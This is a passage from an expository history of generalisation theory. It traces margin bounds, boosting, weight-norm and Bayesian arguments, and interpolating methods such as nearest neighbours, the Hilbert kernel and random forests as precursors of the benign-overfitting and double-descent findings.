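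This affected what each group advised. Vallet, Skurichina and Krämer regarded the peak as a defect of a particular calculation and looked for ways to remove it, and Duin recommended methods that avoided it. Belkin and colleagues argued that very large models that fit the training data exactly usually outperform the best small model and are easier to train. Shi and colleagues, whose own methods come from statistical physics, divide the credit similarly. They call the physicists' papers the first to observe double descent, and credit later research with recognising what it meant for modern machine learning.

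## Earlier theories in which a large model need not overfit

Some theorists of the 1990s had a general reason to want a large model, which the physicists and pattern-recognition researchers who recorded the peak had not given. These theorists measured capacity by the width of a margin, the size of the weights or a prior probability over functions. On any of these measures, a model with more parameters than data points can count as simple.

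### Wide margins in spaces with many dimensions

In 1992 Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik published the training method that became the support vector machine. It makes a curved boundary flat by giving each input extra coordinates. Suppose the numbers −2 and 2 belong to one class and 0 to the other. No single cut on the number line separates the classes. But if each $x$ becomes the point $(x, x^2)$, the points are (−2, 4), (2, 4) and (0, 0), and a horizontal line at height 2 separates the classes with a margin of 2.

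For pictures of 256 pixels, the products of up to three pixels already give about 2.9 million coordinates. The method never has to calculate these coordinates, because it uses only the dot products between examples, and a simple function called a kernel gives those products directly from the original inputs. For example, $(1+xz)^2$ is the dot product of $(1,\sqrt2x,x^2)$ and $(1,\sqrt2z,z^2)$.

Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, describe a typical case as about 10,000 examples in a million dimensions. Perfect separation is then usually easy, and many flat boundaries achieve it, including some that predict very badly. Vapnik's prescription was to choose the weights $w$ that make the smallest margin as large as possible:

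$$\max_w\ \min_i\ \frac{y_i\,\langle w,\phi(x_i)\rangle}{\|w\|},$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of coordinates and $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The justification is Vapnik's margin theorem: with data of radius $R$ and a margin of $\Delta$, the VC dimension is at most about $R^2/\Delta^2$ in any number of dimensions. As Schapire and colleagues point out, this left a gap, because the resulting guarantee depended on the margin to expect on test points, which nobody knows. John Shawe-Taylor and colleagues closed it in the 1990s with bounds that use the margins on the training examples. For a classifier with no training errors, the bound on test error is proportional to $R^2/(\Delta^2 n)$, apart from logarithmic factors.

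Two decades before the random-label experiments, a respected method routinely used far more dimensions than examples. Its theory contradicted the advice to use fewer parameters than data points and, for cleanly separable data, the belief that zero training error means poor prediction. The theory did not support fitting noisy data exactly. For such data, Corinna Cortes and Vapnik introduced a "soft margin", which accepts some training errors in exchange for a wider margin on the other examples.

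### AdaBoost and the margins of a vote

AdaBoost, an algorithm by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, trains simple classifiers in sequence and combines them by weighted vote. Each new classifier gives more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Schapire and colleagues used it to combine decision trees that recognise the 26 letters of the alphabet. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%. After five rounds, the combined classifier had no training errors and a test error of 8.4%. After 1,000 rounds, it had more than two million tree nodes, but its test error had fallen to 3.1%. Freund and Schapire's earlier bound on the test error grew with the number of rounds, so it had predicted that the error would eventually rise.

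Schapire and colleagues' explanation was that training continued to increase the margins of the votes, which the training error does not measure. The margin is the share of the voting weight that goes to the correct label minus the largest share that goes to any wrong one. If 70% of the weight goes to the correct letter and 20% to the runner-up, the margin is 0.5. After five rounds, 7.7% of the training examples had margins below 0.5, and after 100 rounds none did.

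Their theorem for two classes links these margins to test error. Let $H$ be the number of classifiers that could take part in the vote, and $n$ the number of training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every weighted vote satisfies, for every threshold $\theta>0$,

$$\text{test error}\le \left(\text{share of training margins}\le\theta\right)+O\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{\ln n\,\ln H}{\theta^2}+\ln\frac1\delta}\right).$$

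A second version replaces $\ln H$ with the VC dimension of the individual classifiers, up to logarithmic factors. Neither version contains the number of classifiers that actually vote.

The proof replaces the large vote with a small one, in which $N$ voters, drawn at random in proportion to their weights, vote equally. For any example, the chance that the small vote exceeds the large one by more than $\theta/2$ is at most $e^{-N\theta^2/8}$. With $\theta=0.5$ and 150 voters, that is less than 1%. A vote of 1,000 trees with wide margins is therefore almost the same classifier as a vote of 150, and there are few enough small votes for an ordinary counting argument to work. With narrow margins the replacement fails, because a small change in the vote can change the winner.

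Schapire and colleagues illustrated this with a deliberately bad example. Each of their simple classifiers gives one label at a single point and the opposite label everywhere else. A vote of at most $2n$ such classifiers, together with some that always give the same label, can fit any labels, but it predicts badly at other points. Its margins are only about $1/n$, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it. Zhang and colleagues later found that measures that ignore the labels cannot separate good exact fits from bad ones in this way. Margins depend on the labels, so they can differ between true and random ones.

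The guarantee is much too weak to predict an error rate. With a million possible classifiers, a threshold of 0.5 and 99% confidence, the added term is about 0.34 for 10,000 examples and 0.12 for 100,000. Schapire and colleagues admitted this and claimed only that their bounds explained the shape of the curves.

In the online notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024), a statistician who found the neural-network results "very weird, even disturbing" writes that boosting should have made them less surprising. The comparison is fair, since in one experiment AdaBoost's test error fell by more than half after its training error had reached zero. However, that experiment tracked error against the number of boosting rounds, and the test error did not peak when the fit became exact.

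### Breiman's counter-evidence

Leo Breiman tested the margin explanation by designing an algorithm, arc-gv, that provably drives the smallest training margin towards its largest possible value. Arc-gv produced wider margins than AdaBoost but usually predicted worse. Breiman concluded in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms* (1999) that the margin explanation "is not complete".

Reyzin and Schapire repeated the comparison in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity* (2006). They ran both algorithms for 500 rounds, using trees with 16 leaves, and averaged the results over ten random splits of each dataset.

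| Dataset | Test error, AdaBoost (%) | Test error, arc-gv (%) | Smallest margin, AdaBoost | Smallest margin, arc-gv | Tree depth, AdaBoost | Tree depth, arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 | 3.04 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 7.86 | 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46 | 7.69 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 7.23 | 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96 | 1.76 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 7.41 | 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04 | 2.38 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 6.70 | 7.39 |
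| DNA splice sites | 3.18 | 3.45 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 6.67 | 7.12 |

Breiman's finding held on all five datasets. Schapire, defending his own theory, replied with Reyzin that the theorem also depends on the complexity of the individual classifiers. Breiman tried to control for this by fixing the number of leaves, but arc-gv built deeper trees, and allowing deeper trees increases the number of possible trees with the same number of leaves. arc-gv's individual trees also had a larger gap between training and test error.

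This reply fits some datasets better than others. On the digits 1 and 7, the trees were almost equally deep and the gaps were 2.0 and 1.9 percentage points, yet arc-gv's test error was nearly twice AdaBoost's. The large difference on the ionosphere data is less reliable because each test set had only 36 cases.

Reyzin and Schapire also compared the algorithms using trees with a single split, which are all equally simple. AdaBoost had slightly lower test error than arc-gv on four of the five datasets. Arc-gv's smallest margin was larger than AdaBoost's on three of them, but AdaBoost's average margin was much larger on all five, for example 0.27 against 0.07 on the breast-cancer data. This is consistent with the theorem, which depends on all the margins, not only the smallest.

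Breiman's experiments therefore refute the claim that wider margins always mean better predictions, but they do not contradict the theorem. They also show that the theorem is of little use for prediction, because an algorithm that improves one term in the theorem may worsen another by an unknown amount. Breiman's earlier explanation, that boosting mainly reduces variance, also conflicts with an experimental result. On one artificial dataset from Schapire and colleagues, boosting single-split trees cut the error from 40.6% to 12.2% while the measured variance rose.

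### Small weights in large networks

Peter Bartlett, one of Schapire's co-authors, had already proved a related theorem for neural networks. In a 1996 conference paper, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, he started from the observation that networks "often perform successfully" with far fewer training examples than weights. Only seven years earlier, Morgan and Bourlard had called it well known that such networks predict badly. Bartlett published the full version in 1998 as *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*.

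The theorem replaces the VC dimension with a measure that ignores very fine distinctions. A class of functions has fat-shattering dimension $D$ at scale $\gamma$ if $D$ is the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way while keeping each output at least $\gamma$ above or below a chosen reference level for that point. For the VC dimension, any distance from the boundary is enough, however tiny. In the 1996 version, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network in the class satisfies

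$$\text{test error}<\frac{k_\gamma}{n}+\sqrt{\frac2n\left(D\ln\frac{50\,e\,n}{D}\,\log_2(1250n)+\ln\frac4\delta\right)},$$

where $k_\gamma$ is the number of training examples that the network gets wrong or classifies with an output closer to zero than $\gamma$, and $D$ is the dimension at scale $\gamma/16$.

The second half of the argument limits $D$. Take a network with $\ell$ layers and $d$ inputs, each between $-b$ and $b$, and suppose that the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most $A$. Apart from constants and further logarithmic factors, $D$ is then at most

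$$\frac{b^2\,(cA)^{\ell(\ell+1)}\ln d}{\gamma^{2\ell}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. In words, the guarantee depends on how large the weights are, how many layers there are and how clearly the network classifies its training examples, but not on the number of units. In a two-layer network, doubling the limit $A$ makes the bound on $D$ 64 times larger, whereas adding a million hidden units without raising $A$ leaves it unchanged. Bartlett's intuition was that units with small weights stay on the nearly straight part of their S-shaped response, so the whole network behaves much like a linear one.

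Ordinary training also tends to produce clear classifications. If the targets are $+1$ and $-1$ and the average squared training error is 0.01, then at most 4% of the training examples have an output on the wrong side of zero or within 0.5 of it. Bartlett concluded that the theorem supported weight decay and early stopping, two common ways to keep weights small.

This bound is again weak. If $D$ is 100, the square root is about 2.1 for 10,000 examples and still 0.29 for a million. Depth weakens the bound further. In a five-layer network, doubling $A$ multiplies the error term by $2^{15}$, or about 33,000. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017) is part of a later effort to remove such factors. For linear predictors with weights of limited length, the guarantee does not depend on the number of dimensions, and the paper studies when the same can hold for networks of any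 width and depth. One of its bounds measures each layer by the square root of its sum of squared weights. Doubling every weight in a five-layer network then multiplies the bound by only 32.

In 2014 Behnam Neyshabur, Ryota Tomioka and Nathan Srebro revived the idea. They trained networks with one hidden layer on images, without explicit regularisation, and found that test error continued to fall as they widened the layer beyond the size needed to fit the training data exactly. They argued that the number of units did not control capacity, and that the training algorithm must be biased towards solutions that are small in some other sense. Bartlett had shown what small weights would achieve and recommended tools for keeping them small; Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro proposed that training may find small solutions without those tools. Zhang's random-label experiments addressed much the same question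 two years later.

Researchers who took part in this work see the later results as a direct continuation of work from the 1990s. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, a survey of the theory, trace the margin theorems to experiments of the 1990s, some in which overparameterised networks predicted well and others in which adding parameters improved a classifier that already had no training errors. A footnote, citing Zhang's study, adds that researchers observed both phenomena "more recently in neural networks". Srebro likewise says, in the lectures that Gerbelot and colleagues wrote up, that controlling complexity by a norm instead of by dimension was "already realized in the 1990s". These researchers have a stake in the matter, but the texts of 1996 and 1998 support their central point, that the size of a network is a poor measure of its capacity.

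### Regression and the second descent

Belkin and colleagues acknowledged that in margin theory, too, a larger class of functions may contain a classifier with a wider margin. But they objected that the theory does not apply to regression and does not predict the second descent.

The point about regression is correct for margins in the strict sense, because a margin is a distance from a boundary between classes. It does not hold for the wider family of theories based on the size of the weights. In 1998 Schapire and colleagues already cited work by Wee Sun Lee, Bartlett and Robert Williamson that bounds squared error by the sum of the absolute output weights, whatever the number of units. The 2021 survey by Bartlett and colleagues gives a modern version. Take a network with one hidden layer and $d$ inputs between $-1$ and $1$. Let the absolute output weights add up to at most 1, and the absolute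 weights into each hidden unit to at most $B$. For a standard S-shaped response, the Rademacher complexity is then at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}{n}},$$

however wide the layer is. With $B=5$, 784 inputs and 60,000 examples, this is about 0.08. The same quantity limits the gap between training and test error in regression, provided that the outcomes are bounded.

The point about the second descent is stronger, but it can be partly answered. If a larger model contains the smaller one, the smallest norm of an exact fit cannot increase as the model grows, because the extra weights can be set to zero. A guarantee that depends only on the norm will therefore improve or stay the same as the model grows beyond the interpolation threshold. Belkin and colleagues used much the same reasoning and illustrated it by fitting functions to ten data points. The scaled norm of the coefficients was about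 695 with 40 random features and about 159 with 4,000, and the curve fitted with 4,000 features looked smoother.

Srebro makes a similar argument about filling in the missing entries of a large table. Suppose an algorithm writes the table as a product of two narrower tables with $d$ columns each. A small $d$ limits how well the product can fit the known entries. Once an exact fit is possible, a larger $d$ gives the algorithm more exact fits to choose from, so it can get closer to the one with the smallest "nuclear norm", a measure that is smaller for tables with a simple structure. If the nuclear norm is the right measure of complexity for the data, the error on the missing entries falls as $d$ grows.

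For minimum-norm regression with uncorrelated features, one can check how much such a guarantee is worth. If the weights have length at most $B$ and the inputs have length at most $R$, the guarantee for linear predictors is proportional to $BR/\sqrt n$. With $p$ features and $n$ examples, the squared length of the minimum-norm solution is on average about $r^2n/p+s^2n/(p-n)$, where $r^2$ is the signal strength and $s^2$ the noise variance. An input has a squared length of about $p$. Writing $g$ for $p/n$ gives

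$$\frac{B^2R^2}{n}\approx r^2+s^2\,\frac{g}{g-1}.$$

With $r^2=5$ and $s^2=1$, the norm-based quantity is 16 at $g=1.1$, 7 at $g=2$ and 6.25 at $g=5$, and it approaches 6 for very large models. It therefore peaks at the threshold and falls beyond it. But a model that always predicts zero has an error of 6, the average squared outcome, so the guarantee never becomes useful. The quantity also keeps falling beyond $g=1.81$, where the true test error starts to rise again.

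The objection is mostly fair as a historical claim. The theorems of the 1990s assume a limit on the weights or margins and do not describe how the fitted weights change as a model grows. The theorems alone do not imply a second descent, though someone could have derived one by combining them with the physicists' calculations for the minimum-norm solution.

### Why norm guarantees fail on noisy labels

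Noisy data are a more serious problem for the older theory than the shape of the curve. Without noise, the theory accounts for exact fits quite well. If some function of limited complexity gives every outcome correctly, the least complex exact fit is no more complex than that function, so its test error goes to zero as the amount of data grows.

The 2021 survey shows that the norm-based guarantees cannot work for exact fits to noisy data. The guarantees hold for every possible source of inputs, including one that only repeats the training inputs. On such a source, an exact fit predicts the old noisy outcomes, so its expected squared error on new outcomes is twice the noise variance, as it was for the degree-nine polynomial in the sine-wave example. The guarantees must therefore allow for that error, however many examples there are. *Interpolation in Statistical Learning* contains the same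 calculation and notes that all exact fits perform equally badly at the training inputs, although some do far better than others on new inputs.

This explains why the kernel experiments of 2018 were harder for the older theories to account for than Zhang's networks trained on true labels. To show that models fitted exactly to noisy labels predict well, theorists must assume something about the inputs, as Bartlett and his co-authors did in their 2019 theorem on benign overfitting. The margin and weight-size theorems of the 1990s included no such assumption, and the advice that came with them was to stop early or penalise large weights.

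### Priors over functions

Bayesian statisticians had a more direct reason to ignore the number of parameters. A Bayesian starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights, and updates it with the data. This works even when there is too little data to determine the weights. David MacKay, a Cambridge physicist who developed Bayesian methods for neural networks, remarked in 1995 that Bayesians commonly fit models with more parameters than data points.

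The smallest case has two weights and a single example, with features 1 and 2 and outcome 5. If each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1, the posterior mean is (0.83, 1.67), which predicts 4.17 instead of 5. The variance falls from 1 to 1/6 along the direction (1, 2). It stays at 1 in the perpendicular direction, because the example carries no information about that direction. As the assumed noise goes to zero, the posterior mean approaches (1, 2), the minimum-norm solution.

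MacKay had also proposed a way to measure how many parameters the data determine. Each direction in weight space counts as a fraction between 0 and 1, depending on how much the data narrow the prior along it. The total is 5/6 in the example, although the model has two weights. For linear regression the total cannot exceed the number of examples, so a model with a million weights and a hundred examples has at most a hundred well-determined parameters.

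The Bayesian calculation also removes the peak in test error when the prior and noise level are sensible. In the regression example with uncorrelated features, suppose the prior gives each of the $p$ weights a variance of $r^2/p$, so that the total signal strength is right on average. The Bayesian prediction is then ridge regression with the best penalty for that example, and with that penalty the test error has no peak.

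Radford Neal, who is not the Neal of the Montreal thesis, took the idea to its limit in a Toronto doctoral thesis of 1995, which became the book *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* a year later. He considered a network with one hidden layer of $H$ units,

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{H}v_j\,h_j(x),$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the output of the $j$th hidden unit. The prior draws the weights into each hidden unit independently from the same distribution, and gives each output weight $v_j$ mean 0 and variance $\omega^2/H$. For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the covariance of the network's outputs is then

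$$\operatorname{Cov}\left[f(x),f(x')\right]=\omega^2\,\mathbb E\left[h(x)\,h(x')\right].$$

The number of units has cancelled out. Without the division by $H$, the outputs would grow as units were added. As $H$ increases, the central limit theorem makes the outputs at any set of inputs jointly normal, which is the definition of a Gaussian process. An infinitely wide network is therefore a well-defined prior over functions, with a fixed degree of smoothness and a fixed typical size. Neal argued that a Bayesian has no statistical reason to use a smaller network when data are scarce, and that only the available computation limits its size.

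Neal's condition on the weights is weaker than Bartlett's. With $\omega=1$, 10,000 hidden units and normally distributed weights, the squared output weights add up to about 1, but their absolute values add up to about 80, and this second sum grows with the square root of the width. Bartlett's theorem limits the sum of absolute values, so it gives no fixed guarantee for networks drawn from Neal's prior as the width increases. Both theories imply that the number of units is the wrong measure, but they replace it with different measures.

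Of all these ideas, Neal's comes closest to explaining why the largest models in the 2019 experiments predicted best. The average prediction of a Gaussian process is

$$\hat f(x)=k(x)^\top(K+s^2I)^{-1}y,$$

where $K$ contains the covariances between the training inputs and $k(x)$ those between them and the new input. Setting $s^2$ to zero gives a kernel machine that fits the data exactly. Belkin's best predictor, the infinite limit of the random-wave model, was a machine of this kind. Srebro's lectures treat neural networks in the same way, as finite approximations to an infinite one.

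But with noisy data a Bayesian would set $s^2$ above zero, and the prediction would no longer pass through every training example. The theory supported using large models, but not fitting noise exactly. Neal also noticed that, with normal priors, each hidden unit in the infinite network contributes a negligible amount, so the units do not represent useful features of the data. The same limitation applies to later work on very wide networks.

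Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, shows that a Gaussian process, like Zhang's networks, can fit all the labels in a partly corrupted version of CIFAR-10 and still predict reasonably well. The "marginal likelihood", the probability of the training data under the prior, falls as the share of corrupted labels rises, so it depends on the labels, as the margin does. This is good evidence that the Bayesian tools could have described Zhang's result. It does not show that anyone in the 1990s had predicted it, since Wilson's demonstration came after Zhang's.

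Not all Bayesians taught that large models were safe. In his widely used 2006 textbook, Christopher Bishop compares polynomials of different degrees and finds that the marginal likelihood favours an intermediate degree, a result that resembles the usual U-shaped curve. Wilson argues that this is an artefact of the prior, which treats all the coefficients alike and so makes a high-degree polynomial very wiggly and therefore unlikely to have produced the data. In 2000, Carl Rasmussen and Zoubin Ghahramani had used a prior under which higher-order terms tend to have smaller coefficients, in models built from waves, and found that the marginal likelihood then favoured the higher-order models.

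Wilson tested a similar idea on three artificial regression problems, comparing a polynomial of degree 2, one of degree 15, and one of degree 15 with a penalty that grows with the order of the term. The penalised polynomial matched or beat the other two on every problem at every sample size.

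## Methods that fitted their data exactly before deep learning

The theories of the 1990s gave reasons to use large models, but no reason to fit noisy data exactly. Some well-known methods did so anyway. The oldest is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the most similar training example. Each training example is its own nearest neighbour, so the rule has zero training error unless the same input appears with two labels.

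### Nearest neighbours and the price of noise

In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart worked out the error rate of the nearest-neighbour rule as the training set grows without limit. Suppose there are two labels, and the less likely one has probability $q$ at a given input. The best possible classifier predicts the likelier label and errs with probability $q$. With enough data, the nearest neighbour is so close that its label follows practically the same probabilities. The rule errs when the neighbour's label differs from the new input's label, which happens with probability $2q(1-q)$. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, give the result averaged over all inputs: if the best possible error is $R^*$, the rule's limiting error is at most $2R^*(1-R^*)$, which is no more than twice the best possible.

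If a tenth of all labels are wrong at random, the best possible error is 10%. The nearest-neighbour rule errs in 18% of cases, because only the neighbour's label is wrong in 9% and only the new label is wrong in another 9%. (In a further 1% both labels are wrong and therefore agree.) Measured against the correct labels, the rule errs in 10% of cases, equal to the share of wrong training labels. Mallinar and colleagues later found much the same pattern in networks that had fitted flipped labels.

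Whether this counts as good prediction depends on how noisy the labels are. Mitra (2021) points out in *Fitting Elephants* that with 5% wrong labels the limiting error stays below 10%, and that with no noise and no overlap between the classes the predictions become perfect. With 40% wrong labels, however, the limiting error is 48%, barely better than guessing. Taking a vote among many nearby examples removes the extra error, but the method then no longer fits every training label.

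*Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* argues that Cover and Hart's theorem, like boosting, should have made the later findings less surprising. This is fair for Zhang's networks trained on true labels, where there was little noise to fit. It is less fair for the kernel machines of 2018, which stayed close to the best possible error on very noisy labels, whereas fitting noise raises the nearest-neighbour rule's error however much data it has.

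### An exact fit that approaches the best possible prediction

Statisticians call a method consistent if its error approaches the best possible as the training set grows. Devroye, Györfi and Krzyzak (1998), in *The Hilbert Kernel Regression Estimate*, proved that a method can be consistent even though it passes through every noisy training point. Their estimate for inputs with $d$ coordinates is a weighted average of all the training outcomes:

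$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\|x-x_i\|^{-d}}{\sum_{i=1}^n \|x-x_i\|^{-d}}.$$

As $x$ approaches a training input $x_i$, that example's weight grows without limit, so the prediction approaches $y_i$. Donald Shepard had already used such weights to fill in geophysical maps, where the measurements contained little noise.

If the examples lie evenly around $x$, the number within distance $r$ is proportional to $r^d$. With the exponent $d$, the weights of the nearest, second-nearest and third-nearest examples are therefore roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2 and 1/3. With a million examples these weights add up to about 14.4, so the nearest example typically has about 7% of the total weight and the nearest thousand have about half. As the data grow, the share of any single example shrinks towards zero, so the noise averages out. The share of distant examples also shrinks, so the prediction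 depends increasingly on examples near $x$. With a larger exponent the nearest example would dominate, and with a smaller one distant examples would keep too much influence.

Convergence is extremely slow. *AI without networks*, a later analysis of the same estimate, shows that the excess risk is approximately the noise variance divided by $\ln n$, which is 14% of the noise variance with a thousand examples and 7% with a million. Reducing it to 1% would take about $10^{43}$ examples. Devroye and colleagues also proved that the estimate converges only in a weak sense. The chance of a bad prediction at any fixed input goes to zero, but as the data accumulate, a noisy example will occasionally land very close to that input and make the prediction bad again.

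By 2019 this was called benign overfitting. The proof came 21 years before the theorem by Bartlett and his co-authors, but it had little effect on what statisticians taught. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra found that the theory of local averaging usually dismissed exact fits, with only two exceptions, the nearest-neighbour rule and the Hilbert kernel. They quote a textbook on non-parametric statistics that rejects a procedure because it may produce a function that "interpolates the data and hence is not a reasonable estimate". The textbook's first author, László Györfi, also co-wrote the 1998 article.

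### What the 2018 estimators added

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra kept weights that grow without limit near each training point, but made two changes. They averaged only the $k$ nearest neighbours, and they used an exponent below $d/2$, which keeps the average squared weight finite, so a training point that happens to lie very close to the query distorts the prediction less. If the true function has no sudden jumps in value or slope, and $k$ grows at the right rate, the excess risk falls in proportion to $n^{-2/(2+d)}$. No method can guarantee a faster rate for all such functions. *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?* (2018), by Belkin, Alexander Rakhlin and Alexandre Tsybakov, reached this rate first with a slightly different estimator, and Belkin, Hsu and Mitra then tightened their own analysis to match it.

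So exact fitting need not slow learning down, but learning still takes far more data when there are more coordinates. Cutting the excess risk to a tenth takes a hundred times more data with two coordinates and a million times more with ten, the same as for ordinary local averaging.

Their other estimator becomes more accurate as the number of coordinates grows. It divides the space between the training inputs into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and interpolates linearly inside each one. Suppose one corner has a wrong label and the others are right. In ten dimensions, the nearest-neighbour rule assigns the wrong label to the region closest to that corner, about a tenth of the shape. Linear interpolation assigns it only where that corner has more than half of the weight, about a thousandth of the shape. For evenly distributed inputs in $d$ dimensions, the noise adds at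 most $2/(d+2)$ of its variance to the limiting squared error, which is 50% in two dimensions, 17% in ten and 2% in a hundred.

Each mislabelled training point still leaves a small pocket of wrong predictions around it. With more data, the share of the space these pockets take up shrinks towards zero, but there are so many that every input has one nearby. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra suggested that this might explain adversarial examples, in which a barely visible change to an input causes a neural network to misclassify it.

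*Predictive models from interpolation*, a set of lecture slides (Hsu, 2019), lists the nearest-neighbour rule and the Hilbert kernel under "existing theory", so these researchers knew their predecessors' work and built on it. They also conceded that local averaging rarely gives the best predictions in practice. They proved that fitting noise can be harmless, but did not explain why it is harmless in neural networks in particular.

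### Random forests and boosting

Random forests predicted well in practice and also fitted their data exactly. Each tree is trained on a random resample of the training set, drawn with replacement, and the trees then vote. A given example appears in about 63% of the resamples. If every tree grows until it fits its own resample, as is usual for classification, at least about 63% of the trees vote for the example's recorded label, even if it is wrong. The forest therefore almost certainly fits all the training labels.

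Adele Cutler and Guohua Zhao's "perfect random trees" of 2001 used even more randomness, splitting the data at random places until each tree fitted every example. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra show that when there is only one input, averaging many similar trees gives a straight line between neighbouring points, the same result as their own linear interpolation method. Between a point labelled 0 and the next point, labelled 1, each tree jumps from 0 to 1 at a random position. A quarter of the way across, a quarter of the trees have already jumped, so the average is 0.25.

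In *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (2015, published in a journal in 2017), Wyner, Olson and colleagues turned this into a general argument. They claimed that forests and AdaBoost work because they fit the training data exactly, not in spite of it. An exact fit can confine the effect of a wrong label to a tiny region, whereas a smooth model such as a straight line has to shift everywhere to accommodate it. Averaging many exact fits shrinks these regions further, and they called the result "spiked-smooth".

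An example from Wyner and colleagues shows that a classifier that fits its training data exactly can predict well or badly. It has 20 training points on a 20-by-20 grid, one in each row and column. The best possible classifier, called the Bayes rule, predicts $+1$ everywhere, but five of the points are labelled $-1$. A classifier that predicts $-1$ only in those five cells is wrong in 5 of the 400 cells, or 1.25%. A classifier that uses only the horizontal position is wrong in five whole columns, or 25%. Both fit all 20 labels. With more points and a finer grid, the first classifier's error goes to zero. Wyner and colleagues contrast this with a 2006 article by Peter Bickel and colleagues, who wrote that rules that classify every training example correctly do "not approach the Bayes rule whatever be n".

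They then tested real algorithms. For the first row of the table, they used 400 points with 20% wrong labels and no other structure, and counted errors against the best rule. The second row uses 1,000 points, with one class mostly inside a circle, the other mostly outside, and 10% noise. The last two rows use vowel recordings, before and after the researchers flipped 100 of about 3,800 training labels.

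| Test | Nearest neighbour, error (%) | AdaBoost, error (%) | Random forest, error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise (best possible: 0) | 21 | 13 | 6 |
| Circle (best possible: 10) | 20 | 13 | 13 |
| Vowels, original labels | 10.5 | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| Vowels, 100 labels flipped | 12.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |

The nearest-neighbour rule had an error of 20% on the circle, close to Cover and Hart's 18%, with some extra error near the boundary. Forests and boosting fitted the same noise, but doing so added much less to their error.

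With 20 inputs, the harm from fitting wrong labels almost disappeared. Wyner and colleagues trained AdaBoost on 5,000 points, a fifth of them wrongly labelled $-1$. The share of new points that it wrongly labelled $-1$ peaked at 14.3% after nine rounds, then fell to 1.75% after 100 rounds and 0.08% after 1,000. A random forest misclassified only one of 10,000 new points. To explain the improvement, they split AdaBoost's 1,000 rounds into ten blocks of 100. Each block alone was a classifier that fitted the training data exactly. In a smaller example with five inputs, such blocks made mistakes in different places, so many of the mistakes cancelled out in the combined vote.

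This is direct evidence, from before Zhang's experiments, that exact fits to noisy labels can predict well. The evidence that exact fitting causes the good predictions is weaker. Wyner and colleagues acknowledged that a pruned tree, which does not fit exactly, would solve the pure-noise problem perfectly. On the circle the pruned tree did badly, with an error of 18%, but it was a single tree compared with hundreds. A fairer test would compare two forests, one of which stops just short of an exact fit. Their closest test to this boosted trees with a single split, which did not fit exactly and misclassified 141 of 1,000 new points, against 116 for larger trees. The small trees also differ in what they can represent, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exact fitting. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra called the proposal "thought-provoking" but noted that it had no theoretical basis yet.

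In *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets*, Olson, Wyner and Berk (2018) applied the same idea to neural networks. They trained networks with ten hidden layers on 116 small datasets from fields such as medicine and credit scoring, with an average of 155 weights per training example. Without explicit regularisation, the networks generally reached 100% training accuracy, and their test accuracy was on average only 2.4 percentage points below that of random forests. The gap tended to be smallest where the data had little noise. In one artificial example with 400 training points, they split a network into eight smaller ones that each fitted the training data exactly. The smaller networks classified 79% to 82% of new points correctly, and the full network classified 85% correctly. The best possible accuracy was about 90%.

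### Oversized networks in the 1990s

Earlier work on neural networks mostly concerns their size. In 1995 Breiman, reflecting on papers he had refereed for a neural-network conference, asked why heavily parameterised networks don't overfit the data. *Why Don’t Today’s Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, a commentary published with the 2021 version of Zhang's article, presents almost the same question as a "fundamental new theoretical challenge". The question was not new, but Zhang had ruled out some easy answers that were still plausible in 1995, such as that the networks couldn't fit noise, or that programmers stopped the training before the networks fitted it.

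Practitioners had already noticed what Breiman was asking about. In 1991 Gale Martin and James Pittman, who trained networks to read hand-printed letters, reported "only marginal and inconsistent indications" that limiting a network's capacity helped. In *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?* (1996), Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi used an artificial task for which they knew the lowest possible training error. Training never reached it within the number of updates they allowed. They also trained networks to recognise faces, and one with many more weights than training examples predicted better than smaller ones. A shorter version, *Lessons in Neural Network Training* (1997), had the subtitle "Overfitting May Be Harder Than Expected". Larger networks could also reach lower training error, so part of their advantage may have been that they were easier to train.

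Caruana, Lawrence and Giles (2000), in *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, made the most thorough comparison. They began with 21 noisy points from a sine wave. A degree-20 polynomial, with one coefficient per point, overfitted badly. A network with 50 hidden units and 151 weights, about seven per point, gave a good fit even after 100,000 training steps.

They then trained networks with 2 to 800 hidden units, or about 500 to 100,000 weights, on seven problems that included pronouncing English text and steering a car. Each training set had between 100 and 1,000 examples. Using a network that was slightly too small hurt performance more than using one that was far too large. The largest networks did worse than smaller ones on only three of the seven problems, and by so little that the researchers needed many trials to confirm the difference.

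To find out why, Caruana and colleagues compared the predictions of an 800-unit network during training with those of the best smaller networks. Its predictions were first closest to those of the best 10-unit network, then the best 25-unit network, then the best 50-unit network, and so on. Weights start small and take time to grow, so a large network learns simple functions before complicated ones. Stopping training at the right moment therefore gives roughly the model that a well-chosen small network would have learned.

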